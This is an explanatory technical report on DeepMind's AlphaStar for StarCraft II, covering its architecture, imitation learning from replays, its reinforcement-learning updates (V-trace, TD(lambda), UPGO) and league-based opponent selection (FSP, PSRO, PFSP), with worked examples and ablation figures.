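# AlphaStar's league training in StarCraft II: how it works, what it cost, and whether cheaper methods match it

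## StarCraft II, self-play and opponent modelling: the basics

AlphaStar is a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to play the video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's online ranking. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how it learned in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It first imitated recordings of human games, then played a very large number of games in a "league" of other learning programs, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses. The league was expensive to run, and other groups have since tried to achieve similar play at much lower cost. Judging their attempts requires some knowledge of the game, a few machine learning terms and a little game theory.

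### The game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so players act continuously and at the same time. Blizzard Entertainment released it in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998). Standard competitive matches are one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races: the human Terrans, the technologically advanced Protoss or the insect-like Zerg. Each race has different units and buildings and takes different skills to play well.

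*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that opened the game to AI researchers, explains that a player wins by gathering resources (minerals and a gas), putting up production buildings, raising an army and destroying every building the opponent owns. Players have to choose between spending on workers, who bring in more resources later, and spending on soldiers, who bring safety or a quick win now. Because growth compounds, early mistakes hurt most. *Starcraft* (Dor, 2024), a history of the first game, describes a professional who misclicked in a tournament match and cancelled a base he was building. He lost 100 minerals and some time, and resigned immediately.

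Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so they have to send units to scout. Good players can infer a lot from what a scout sees. Buildings unlock units in a fixed order, so a Zerg player who wants Mutalisks, a flying unit, needs a Spawning Pool, then a Lair, then a Spire. An opponent who sees the Spire knows to expect Mutalisks. Players also learn from what is missing. In one of Dor's examples, a player finds no Barracks in a Terran base and concludes that it is hidden elsewhere and that an attack will follow.

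A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Each AlphaStar action specifies what to do (out of several hundred types), which of its units should do it, where on the map, and how long to wait before observing the game again. These choices combine into roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at every step, compared with a few dozen in a chess position, although many of them have nearly the same effect. The number depends on the interface. The 2017 version, in which a program pointed and clicked somewhat like a person, had about 10<sup>8</sup>. Human players take between 30 and 300 actions per minute (APM), and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

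### How an agent learns to play

An agent is a program that observes and acts. Its policy, usually written π(a | s), is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action a, given the history s of what the agent has observed so far. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network.

The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. AlphaStar's basic reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. To provide guidance before then, training also produces a value function, V(s), which predicts the final reward from the current situation. If draws are rare enough to ignore, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

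Imitation learning trains the policy on recorded human games, or replays. The policy predicts what the human did next in each situation, and training makes the human's actual choice more probable. This produces competent play fairly quickly, but its quality depends on the skill of the people the policy copies.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy according to the results of its play. Actions that turn out better than the value function predicted become more probable, and those that turn out worse become less probable. This pairing of a policy with a value function is usually called actor-critic (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*).

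Reinforcement learning alone does badly at StarCraft II. The standard agents that Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained on the full game in 2017 made no significant progress. To explain why, the AlphaStar team gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will at first handle them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find a complete, working air strategy by chance, because that takes thousands of steps. Human replays get the agent past this problem because people have already found such strategies.

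### Why training against oneself can go in circles

Reinforcement learning in a two-player game needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent itself, so it is always available and always exactly as strong as the learner. IBM used self-play to train TD-Gammon, its 1992 backgammon program, and DeepMind later used it to train AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi.

Self-play has trouble when strategies form cycles. Burgun, in *Designing Strategy*, gives the version most StarCraft players know: a rush (an all-out early attack) beats economy, economy beats defence, and defence beats a rush. The game designer David Sirlin worked through a case from the first StarCraft in an essay reposted on the fan forum Team Liquid in 2011. A Zerg player who sacrifices growth for an immediate attack will probably overrun someone who built only economy. A moderate build with some early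 defence will probably hold and then win, because the attacker has no economy left. But the moderate build falls behind a pure economy build that nobody attacks.

The table illustrates this cycle with invented numbers. Each entry is the chance that the plan on the left beats the plan at the top.

| | Rush | Economy | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| **Economy** | 10% | 50% | 60% |
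| **Defence** | 70% | 40% | 50% |

If an agent that always plays economy trains against a copy of itself, it learns to rush, which wins 90% of the time. Its copy then rushes too, so the agent learns to defend. Against a defending copy, it returns to economy. Each version beats the one before it, so a researcher who compared only neighbouring versions would see steady improvement. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post announcing the Grandmaster result, describes the same failure as forgetting, in which an agent keeps improving against its current self but loses the ability to beat an older version.

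Games with such cycles are non-transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so an agent that beats its latest version has improved. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, note that most games have both transitive and non-transitive elements. StarCraft does too. A player with much better execution will beat a weak one with almost any plan, so the cycles matter most between players of similar skill.

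Two terms from game theory describe what self-play misses here. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent, so in the table a rush is the best response to economy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing. The table has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one plan, but it has one in which both players choose randomly, rushing in one game in seven, playing economy in two and defence in four. Each plan wins exactly half its games against that mixture. The rush is the rarest choice even though it has the most lopsided win in the table, because the threat of it is enough to keep opponents defending. Sirlin made much the same point about the real game, where early rushes were not all that common but kept players from habitually choosing pure economy.

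A strategy's exploitability measures how often the best response beats it. Always playing economy is highly exploitable because a rush beats it 90% of the time. Choosing among the three plans with equal probability is much less exploitable, since the best response, again the rush, wins about 57% of the time. No response wins more than 50% of the time against the equilibrium mixture.

Fictitious self-play (FSP) is one remedy for the cycling. The agent trains against a uniform mixture of all its earlier versions, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. DeepMind found that FSP alone did not produce strong StarCraft agents. AlphaStar's league extends it by training agents more often against difficult opponents and adding agents trained to exploit the others.

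A three-by-three table only partly describes StarCraft, because players can scout and react. On Team Liquid, the user who posted Sirlin's essay complained that it ignored scouting, and another pointed out that an army can decline to fight the units that counter it. A player who sees a rush coming can change plan, so a real strategy is a rule for reacting to what the player sees. But scouting fails often enough that players still have to guess (Burgun mentions the luck involved in finding a hidden barracks). There is also direct evidence of cycles from matches among existing programs for the first StarCraft. *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) used the results and found that some programs beat one another in rock-paper-scissors fashion.

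Nobody can compute an exact best response to a neural network playing StarCraft II. Instead, researchers train a new agent against a frozen one and measure how often it wins. This win rate is only a lower bound on how often the frozen agent can be beaten, because a better attacker might win more. Human players are often better attackers. TStarBot1, one of two agents in *TStarBots* (2018), could defeat all of the game's built-in computer opponents, but it lost consistently to people once they noticed its tendency to rush with Zerglings, early Zerg fighters that take few resources to produce.

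### Three meanings of opponent modelling

Playing an equilibrium is safe, but it can win fewer games than a strategy chosen for a particular opponent. Against someone who always plays economy, the equilibrium mixture above wins only 50% of games, while a rush would win 90%. Choosing the rush requires knowing something about the opponent, and it is risky because a player who always rushes loses 70% of games to defence. Tavares found this trade-off among StarCraft programs, where leaving the equilibrium helped against weak opponents but playing it was safer against strong ones.

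*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the observed history and predicts something about that agent, such as its next actions, its general type (for example, aggressive or defensive), or its goals and plans. Game researchers use "opponent modelling" more loosely, in three senses that need to be distinguished.

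One approach is to train against varied opponents so that the finished policy can cope with all of them. The agent need not represent the particular opponent it faces. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) lists a case of this kind as an opponent model, on the grounds that the learned policy absorbs the opponent's behaviour as if it were part of the environment. Under Albrecht and Stone's definition, this approach hardly counts as opponent modelling.

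Another is inferring the present opponent's plan during a game, as a human does on spotting a Spire. The inference can be explicit, where part of the system outputs a prediction, or implicit in the network's memory. Gehring (2018), in *high level strategy selection under partial observability in starcraft brood war*, trained a program for the first StarCraft to switch strategies according to what it could see. It won substantially more often against strong community programs than a version with a fixed strategy did. Gehring also tried training the program to predict the full game state, and called the results encouraging. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, argue that explicit models need a lot of data and adapt poorly to unfamiliar opponents. Their own implicit method adapts after a few interactions, but they tested it on two poker games and a small grid version of soccer, which are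 far simpler than StarCraft.

The last meaning of opponent modelling is adapting to one opponent across several games. Tavares built MegaBot for tournaments of the first StarCraft. Before each match it chose one of three existing programs to play, and it learned from the results which choices worked. It did better than any of the three alone and finished in the top half of two competitions. It got no further because none of the three could beat the strongest entrants, so knowing which opponent it faced was of little use.

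AlphaStar relied on varied training opponents and on its network's memory. This memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from step to step, so something scouted minutes ago can still affect the next action. It may well encode information about the opponent's likely plan, but AlphaStar did not explicitly predict the opponent's strategy. ROA-Star, a later system, added such a prediction. AlphaStar also did not adapt across games. In its online test it had no access to its opponents' identities, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

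### The ladder of opponents

Claims about StarCraft agents mean little unless the opponent is named. The weakest benchmark opponent is the built-in AI, the scripted player that comes with the game. It has ten levels, and the top three cheat by taking extra resources or seeing through the fog of war. Its hand-written rules make its strategies narrow and easy to exploit. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that introduced the program, rates "Elite", the strongest level that does not cheat, as roughly equal to a human player in the Gold league.

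Human players meet on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which sorts them into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Master and Grandmaster. The leagues are based on a numerical match-making rating (MMR). Under Blizzard's model, a player rated r beats a player rated r′ with a probability of about Φ((r − r′)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player rated 568 points above an opponent therefore wins about 84% of their games.

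The built-in AI is far weaker than the players at the top of this ladder. AlphaStar's Protoss agent, when trained only by imitation, beat the built-in Elite AI in 96% of Protoss-against-Protoss games. On Battle.net, the imitation-only agents averaged 3,699 MMR, better than 84% of ranked players but more than 2,000 points below the final AlphaStar. A win rate near 100% against the built-in AI therefore shows that an agent plays sensible StarCraft, but is little evidence that it could compete in Master.

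Professionals have the highest ratings. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised the AlphaStar team, was rated about 6,336. Professional matches also test how well players can work out an opponent's habits, which the online ladder mostly does not, because the same two players meet several times in a tournament series.

AlphaStar started from 971,000 human replays and reached Grandmaster after a league of twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. This report examines how much of that was necessary.

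## How one AlphaStar agent learns from replays and from games

All twelve agents in AlphaStar's league use the same neural network design and learn in the same two stages, first by imitating replays and then by playing games. The league mainly determines which opponents an agent plays, so one agent's learning can be understood on its own. That learning has several separate parts, and anyone building a cheaper AlphaStar has to decide which to keep.

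### From observation to action

AlphaStar plays through the game's "raw interface", which supplies data about units directly instead of a picture of the screen. At each agent step (one observation followed by one action), it receives a list of up to 512 entities, mostly units and buildings, with each one's type, owner, position, health and current orders. The list omits units hidden by the fog of war and gives little more than owner and position for opposing units outside the agent's camera view. AlphaStar also receives single numbers, such as its stock of minerals and the time elapsed, and a 128 × 128 map with layers for terrain height, visibility and where units can walk or build.

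The raw interface makes learning much easier than pointing and clicking does. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) compared the two on a small task, building up a Protoss economy at the start of a game. A point-and-click agent has to move the camera, select something and then place a building, which allows about 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> combinations. The raw interface needs only one action, with about 17 million possibilities. The raw-interface agent learned the task, while the point-and-click agent made no visible progress. Liu concludes that AlphaStar solved an easier problem than the one DeepMind and Blizzard had set researchers in 2017.

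The network has a separate encoder for each kind of input. A transformer processes the entity list. It lets each entity's representation draw on information from every other entity, so the numbers that represent a soldier can reflect the three enemies next to it. AlphaStar also writes a 32-number summary of each entity onto the map at the entity's position, which DeepMind calls a scatter connection. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, then processes the units and terrain together and shrinks the map to a 16 × 16 grid.

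The LSTM, the memory component, then takes in the encoders' outputs and its own state from the previous step. It has three layers of 384 units, according to *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a set of notes on DeepMind's architecture file.

No network can have a separate output for each of 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions, so AlphaStar builds an action one part at a time. An attack might go as follows:

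1. Action type: attack.
2. Delay: observe again in 8 frames, or about a third of a second.
3. Queue: carry out the order now, not after the units' existing orders.
4. Units: these five soldiers.
5. Target: this point on a 256 × 256 grid (or, for some actions, a particular unit).

Each choice is an input to the later ones, so the probability of the whole action is the product of the conditional probabilities of its parts, π(type | s) × π(delay | s, type) × π(queue | s, type, delay) and so on. The published overview lists the delay before the next observation last, but in the architecture diagram by Vinyals and colleagues the network chooses it second, before any units.

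Selecting units is hard because their number keeps changing, so AlphaStar uses a pointer network. The network gives every entity on the list a "key" vector, produces a "query" vector from the choices made so far, and picks an entity whose key matches the query well. It can repeat this up to 64 times for one action. Hand-written rules exclude choices that make no sense for the action type, and Liu counts these rules as another use of human knowledge.

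Vinyals and colleagues tested these design choices by training several versions of the network by imitation alone and playing them against the built-in Elite AI. The simplest version won 0% of its games. Adding the delay output raised this to 7%, the pointer network to 36%, the transformer to 71% and scatter connections to 87%. Later groups could copy the design from the publication, so they got this improvement without paying for the experiments.

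The full network has 139 million weights, but it needs only 55 million of them to play. Many of the rest presumably belong to the value functions, which AlphaStar uses only in training.

### Copying human players

The 971,000 replays used in the imitation stage, which DeepMind calls supervised learning, came from players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. DeepMind trained one policy for each race. At each step of a replay, the policy outputs probabilities for each part of the next action, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human's action and those probabilities.

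KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The human took one action, a, so p is 1 for a and 0 for every other action, and the formula reduces to −log q(a). The loss is 0.69 if the policy gave that action a 50% probability and 3.0 if the probability was 5%.

In the same opening position, one human player prepares a rush and another builds up an economy. Without information about their intentions, a policy trained to imitate them can only learn how common each choice is. AlphaStar therefore also receives a statistic z, which summarises the strategy of the player it is copying. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in order and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. Because z covers the whole game, it reflects what the player did later, and the policy learns to treat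 it as a plan. DeepMind set z to zero in 10% of cases, so the same network also learned to play without a plan. It played without one in its online test.

DeepMind then fine-tuned the policy on 16,000 winning replays from players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss-against-Protoss games, this raised its win rate against the Elite AI from 87% to 96%.

On Battle.net, the fine-tuned agents reached 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg. All three were rated more than 2,200 points below the players in the fine-tuning games, and the Zerg agent barely exceeded the minimum rating for the main dataset. A likely reason is that small mistakes lead an imitator into situations that good players rarely get into, so the replays contain few examples of how to handle them. The agents did learn the broad outline of the whole game from nearly a million replays, including how to build every unit.

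### Exploring without getting lost

In the second stage, agents learn by playing one another. The main reward is the result of the game. AlphaStar does not discount it, so a win after twenty minutes is worth as much as a win after five.

This reward doesn't help the agent learn a strategy that works only when every step is done. In a 2020 master's thesis, David Choi, one of AlphaStar's lead authors at DeepMind, gives the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. A Banshee raid requires scouting, a series of buildings, research and careful handling, and skipping any one of these steps is worse than not attempting the raid.

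AlphaStar relies on human data here in two further ways. One is pseudo-rewards, which are extra rewards for following a human strategy. In many training games, the agent receives a z from a randomly chosen replay, and the pseudo-rewards measure how closely it follows that z. In Liu's account, based on a small-scale reimplementation, the replay matches the race and map of the current game, and the program compares the agent with the human player throughout the game.

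The pseudo-reward for the build order uses the edit distance between the agent's sequence and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core, and the agent built a second Gateway instead of the Assimilator, the edit distance is 1. The pseudo-reward for what was present in the game uses the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. If the human had Stalkers and Oracles while the agent had Stalkers and Zealots, the entries for Oracles and Zealots differ, so the distance is 2. Each type of pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25% and has its own value function. None of them specifies how to fight, so the agent has to learn how to win with the plan.

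The other is a penalty, again a KL divergence, for departing from the policy that imitation produced (the supervised policy). Suppose the supervised policy builds aircraft in 10% of games. Early defeats could push the agent's own rate close to zero, and it would then get little further practice with them. The penalty discourages the agent from abandoning options that people use. It applies throughout training, so the replays continue to influence the agent.

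### Deciding which actions deserve credit

A game involves thousands of actions and produces one result. To divide up the credit, AlphaStar uses an actor-critic update, which changes the network's weights θ in the direction

ρ<sub>t</sub> ( G<sub>t</sub> − V(s<sub>t</sub>) ) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

The last factor is the change in the weights that makes action a<sub>t</sub> more probable. The return, G<sub>t</sub>, is an estimate of how the game turned out from step t onwards. The bracket is therefore how much better or worse the game went than the value function predicted. AlphaStar combines three techniques, which differ in how they calculate G<sub>t</sub> and whether they use the weight ρ<sub>t</sub>.

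**V-trace** adjusts for out-of-date experience. Some machines play games while others update the network, so the policy that chose an action, π′, is usually a little older than the policy being trained, π. V-trace multiplies the action's contribution to the update by ρ = min( π(a | s) / π′(a | s), 1 ). If the older policy had a 40% chance of choosing an attack and the current one has a 10% chance, the attack gets a weight of 0.25. If the current policy is more likely to attack than the older one, V-trace caps the weight at 1 so that a few unusual actions don't dominate the update.

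V-trace also multiplies such weights together when it uses later events to evaluate an earlier action. In StarCraft II, two policies can play almost identically and still have low ratios, because sending a unit to one grid square or to its neighbour has practically the same effect but counts as two different actions. After ten steps with a ratio of 0.5, the product is below 0.001, so the later result has almost no effect on how the earlier action is evaluated. AlphaStar reduces this problem by treating the action type, the delay and the other parts of an action as independent and correcting them separately.

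**TD(λ)**, short for temporal difference learning, trains the value function. It moves each prediction towards a mixture of the next prediction and what happened later:

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + (1 − λ) V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) + λ G<sub>t+1</sub>

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. AlphaStar does not correct this update for out-of-date experience, which biases the predictions somewhat towards how well older policies would have done but makes them less noisy.

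**UPGO**, the upgoing policy update, is the AlphaStar team's own addition. It calculates the return as

G<sup>U</sup><sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + G<sup>U</sup><sub>t+1</sub>, if Q(s<sub>t+1</sub>, a<sub>t+1</sub>) ≥ V(s<sub>t+1</sub>)

G<sup>U</sup><sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + V(s<sub>t+1</sub>), otherwise

Q(s, a) estimates the outcome after taking action a in situation s. AlphaStar approximates it as the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. The condition therefore holds if the agent's next action left it at least as well off as the value function had predicted. If it holds, UPGO keeps following the real game; otherwise, it stops there and uses the prediction.

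Take an invented game with three actions. The agent starts with a value of 0.1. It puts up a building that produces aircraft, and because the opponent has no defence against them, the value rises to 0.4. It then raids the opponent's workers, which raises the value to 0.6. Finally, it flies into a group of defenders and loses, for a reward of −1. The other rewards are 0. The calculation runs backwards:

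- Step 3: nothing follows, so the return is −1.
- Step 2: the next action had Q = −1, well below the predicted 0.6. UPGO stops and uses the prediction, so the return is 0.6.
- Step 1: the next action had Q = 0.6, above the predicted 0.4. UPGO follows the game, so the return is again 0.6.

| Action | V before it | Final result − V | UPGO return | UPGO return − V | TD(λ) target, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
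| 1. Prepare aircraft | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2. Raid workers | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3. Fly into defenders | 0.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 |

When all its weights equal 1, V-trace amounts to an update based on the final result, which makes all three actions less probable. UPGO makes only the blunder less probable and makes the two actions before it more probable. If the third action had won the game, all three UPGO returns would have been 1 and all three actions would have become more probable. Because UPGO counts good continuations towards earlier actions but mostly ignores bad ones, it helps an agent keep a promising plan that it still carries out badly.

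This makes UPGO optimistic and dependent on accurate predictions. If the position before the blunder was much worse than the predicted 0.6, UPGO has rewarded a bad raid. TD(λ) lowers that prediction after the loss. AlphaStar also uses V-trace alongside UPGO.

To measure the effect of each technique, DeepMind trained an agent against a fixed mixture of ten opponents, all early league exploiters. With V-trace alone, it won 49% of its games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

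### A value function with both players' observations

Giving the value function the opponent's observations during training, as well as the agent's own, had a larger effect than either of these changes. With the same kind of fixed opponents, the agent won 82% of its games when the value function had this information and 22% when it didn't.

The benefit comes from less noisy updates. Suppose the agent builds a second base while its opponent secretly prepares a rush. A value function that has only the agent's observations might predict 0.2. When the agent loses, the update is −1.2, which strongly discourages building the second base even though the agent could not see the attack coming. A value function that also has the opponent's observations might predict −0.7, which makes the update only −0.3. When the opponent is not preparing a rush, the better-informed prediction is higher, so a win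 produces a smaller update too. Over many games, the average direction of the updates stays about the same, but they vary less, so the agent needs fewer games to learn the same thing.

AlphaStar can use the opponent's hidden information only in training, because a real opponent does not share their screen. It does not need this information in a match, since the policy chooses the actions and the value function only evaluates them. The policy never receives the hidden information, so the agent still has to scout. Yekun lists another input that only the value functions receive, a set of running scores such as resources collected, enemy units destroyed and time that production buildings spent idle.

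Groups with small budgets may want to copy this because it needs no additional games or replays. When two programs play each other, both sides' observations are already available.

### How much of the strength came from human data

DeepMind also tested training without human data in a simplified setting, where all the agents played Protoss against Protoss on a single map, Kairos Junction. Reinforcement learning ran for 10<sup>10</sup> agent steps and used only main agents, which played half their games against themselves and half against earlier versions. DeepMind then gave each agent an Elo rating, a relative rating also used in chess, based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. A program that never acts is rated zero, and the built-in AIs are rated on the same scale for comparison.

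| Player | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| *Built-in Very Easy AI* | 418 |
| *Built-in Elite AI* | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with the statistic z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent did worse than the Very Easy AI, which almost any beginner can beat. An agent trained only to imitate human replays, without playing any games, did far better.

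Starting from the imitation policy, reinforcement learning gained only 84 points when it had no further access to human data. With the penalty and z, which kept human data in use during training, it gained 604. Most of the improvement from playing games therefore depended on continued use of human data. This fits DeepMind's explanation that an agent trained without that data stops trying most strategies. The penalty added 380 points and z then added 140, but this split is less certain because DeepMind did not test z without the penalty.

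This evidence suggests that computing power is a poor substitute for replays. The agent without human data reached 149 points after ten billion steps of play, while another agent reached 936 by learning from replays that Blizzard releases for free. Groups that cannot afford long training runs therefore have the most reason to keep using replays.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what would happen at full scale. AlphaStar's learning machines processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 10<sup>10</sup> steps would take them a little over two days, while the real league ran for 44 days. An agent without human data might improve very slowly at first and much faster once it had found a few workable strategies.

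Liu argues that z and the penalty encourage AlphaStar to imitate people instead of finding new tactics. If so, they could help an agent for the first few days and hold it back later, and a two-day experiment would measure only the benefit. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat it without using any. That precedent is limited, because AlphaGo Zero saw the whole board and could therefore search through future positions, whereas AlphaStar does no search and cannot see most of what its opponent is doing.

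The choice of test agents probably also favours agents trained on human data. Seventeen test agents were trained to follow particular strategies, such as early flying units, which DeepMind chose by setting z. The other forty were early agents from the full league, which had all started from imitation. An agent that had learned its own style would not have practised against any of them. This is unlikely to explain a rating below the Very Easy AI, but it could exaggerate the gaps between higher-rated agents.

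In another respect, the experiment may understate AlphaStar's dependence on replays, because it left out the exploiters. In the full league, exploiters regularly reset to the supervised policy, so each new search for weaknesses also starts from a policy trained on human replays. DeepMind did not measure how much this contributes.

These results compare using the replays with not using them at all, so they don't show how well AlphaStar would have done with 100,000 replays instead of 971,000, or with replays from weaker players. The best available evidence on these questions comes from later systems, which trained on replay collections of different sizes.

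## How the league chooses opponents

Reinforcement learning trains an AlphaStar agent to beat the opponents it meets, so what it learns depends heavily on those opponents. The league's method for choosing them builds on several older ideas, starting with self-play, and each later idea fixes a particular fault.

### From self-play to fictitious play

Self-play opponents are equally strong, which matters because an agent learns almost nothing from an opponent it always beats, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). Small changes to the agent's policy don't affect the result of those games. AlphaStar's version of self-play matches the latest main agents of all three races with one another, so the Terran agent also plays the current Protoss and Zerg agents.

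Self-play can cycle through strategies without lasting improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game (one in which one side's gain is the other's loss) is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A difference in ratings settles every match in the transitive part, while in the cyclic part an agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Self-play can make lasting progress only in the transitive part.

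Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, deals with cycles by having each player find the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Each response is then included in the average that the opponent responds to in later rounds. Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

The invented table of rush, economy and defence from the start of this report illustrates this. Suppose the first plan is economy and both players share one history. Rush is then the best response for three rounds, because it does so well against the economy game in the history. By then the history contains enough rushes to make defence better. Defence stays best for about 18 rounds before economy returns. Self-play would have completed the cycle seven times in that period. Fictitious play cycles more and more slowly because each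 new round changes the average less.

Convergence is slow, though. After those 22 rounds, the history is 5% economy, 14% rush and 82% defence, whereas the equilibrium is 29% economy, 14% rush and 57% defence.

Brown's method also works with complete plans, which specify what to do in every situation. A game with only ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 such plans. In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced fictitious self-play (FSP), which works with the choices at each decision and learns from sampled games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that FSP draws on a 2006 result by Leslie and Collins, which allows best responses to be approximate. The 2016 work used one neural network to learn best responses and another to imitate the average of past play. AlphaStar needs no second network because it stores frozen copies of its agents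 and draws one for each game. Playing against randomly drawn copies is, in effect, playing against their average strategy.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put these methods into one framework, policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with a small set of policies for each player.
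2. Play them against each other and record the results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to give each policy a probability. These probabilities form the meta-strategy.
4. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add it to the set and return to step 2.

Several familiar algorithms differ only in step 3.

| Method | Opponents of the policy in training |
|---|---|
| Self-play | The current policy only |
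| Iterated best response | The most recently finished policy only |
| Fictitious play | All finished policies, equally often |
| Double oracle | Finished policies, in the proportions of a Nash equilibrium among them |

Double oracle solves the rush, economy and defence game much faster than fictitious play. It starts with economy and adds the rush. The equilibrium between those two plans is always to rush, so it adds defence next. It then calculates the equilibrium among all three, finds that no plan beats it, and stops. Fictitious play had to add the rush three times to shift the average. If each addition were a neural network trained from scratch, that would mean training much the same agent three times.

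But a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may be unprepared for other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the set at least a small chance of being selected. They also note that training new policies from scratch is slow, because each one has to relearn basic skills. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill the payoff table as the framework's main use of computing. AlphaStar's league produced roughly 900 players, which gives about 400,000 possible pairings.

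AlphaStar's league is related to PSRO but needs less computation to train agents and measure their win rates. Its main agents continue training instead of starting again, and a coordinating program continually updates its win-rate estimates instead of completing the full table before each new round.

Continuing from an existing policy can reduce variety. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, trained agents for a simulated football game with PSRO and then with a small league. Starting each new policy from the previous one saved a lot of computation, but the policies ended up playing similarly. The researchers restored some variety by giving the policies different rewards. AlphaStar gets its variety mostly from its exploiters, many of which do start again.

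### Prioritising the opponents that matter

FSP wastes games. After a few weeks of training, a main agent beats most of its early copies nearly every time, yet FSP continues to choose them as often as any other opponent. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses win rates to decide who plays. If x<sub>B</sub> is the estimated probability that the learning agent beats frozen player B, PFSP chooses B with probability

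P(B) = f(x<sub>B</sub>) / Σ<sub>C</sub> f(x<sub>C</sub>)

where the sum covers all the candidates. Vinyals and colleagues use two versions of f:

f<sub>hard</sub>(x) = (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>

f<sub>var</sub>(x) = x(1 − x)

The table shows how they divide an agent's games among three opponents that it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time.

| Rule | Beaten 90% | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
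| FSP | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f<sub>hard</sub>, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| f<sub>hard</sub>, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f<sub>var</sub> | 18% | 50% | 32% |

For p = 2, the three weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. They add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71% of the games. A larger p gives the hardest opponents even more of the games, and a p close to zero approximates FSP. The published methods give no value for p. Two open reimplementations, DI-engine (*Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*) and mini-AlphaStar (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*), both use p = 2 for main agents.

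The rule matters most in a large league. Suppose a main agent beats each of 300 old players 95% of the time, but beats a new exploiter only 20% of the time. Under FSP, the agent would face the exploiter in one game out of 301. With f<sub>hard</sub> and p = 2, it would face the exploiter in 46% of PFSP games. Once the agent beats the exploiter 80% of the time, this falls to 5%.

PFSP therefore changes the goal as well as the speed of learning. FSP rewards a high average win rate, which an agent can achieve while losing every game to one rare strategy. The f<sub>hard</sub> weighting in PFSP pushes the agent to improve its worst match-up.

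Training against the hardest opponent sometimes works badly, because an agent that loses every game gets little information about which of its actions helped. f<sub>var</sub> therefore favours opponents of similar strength. It is largest at a 50% win rate and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it.

DeepMind compared the opponent-selection methods in the same simplified setting as the human-data experiment, again for 10<sup>10</sup> steps. None of these leagues had exploiters. The last column measures forgetting by the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

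| Opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
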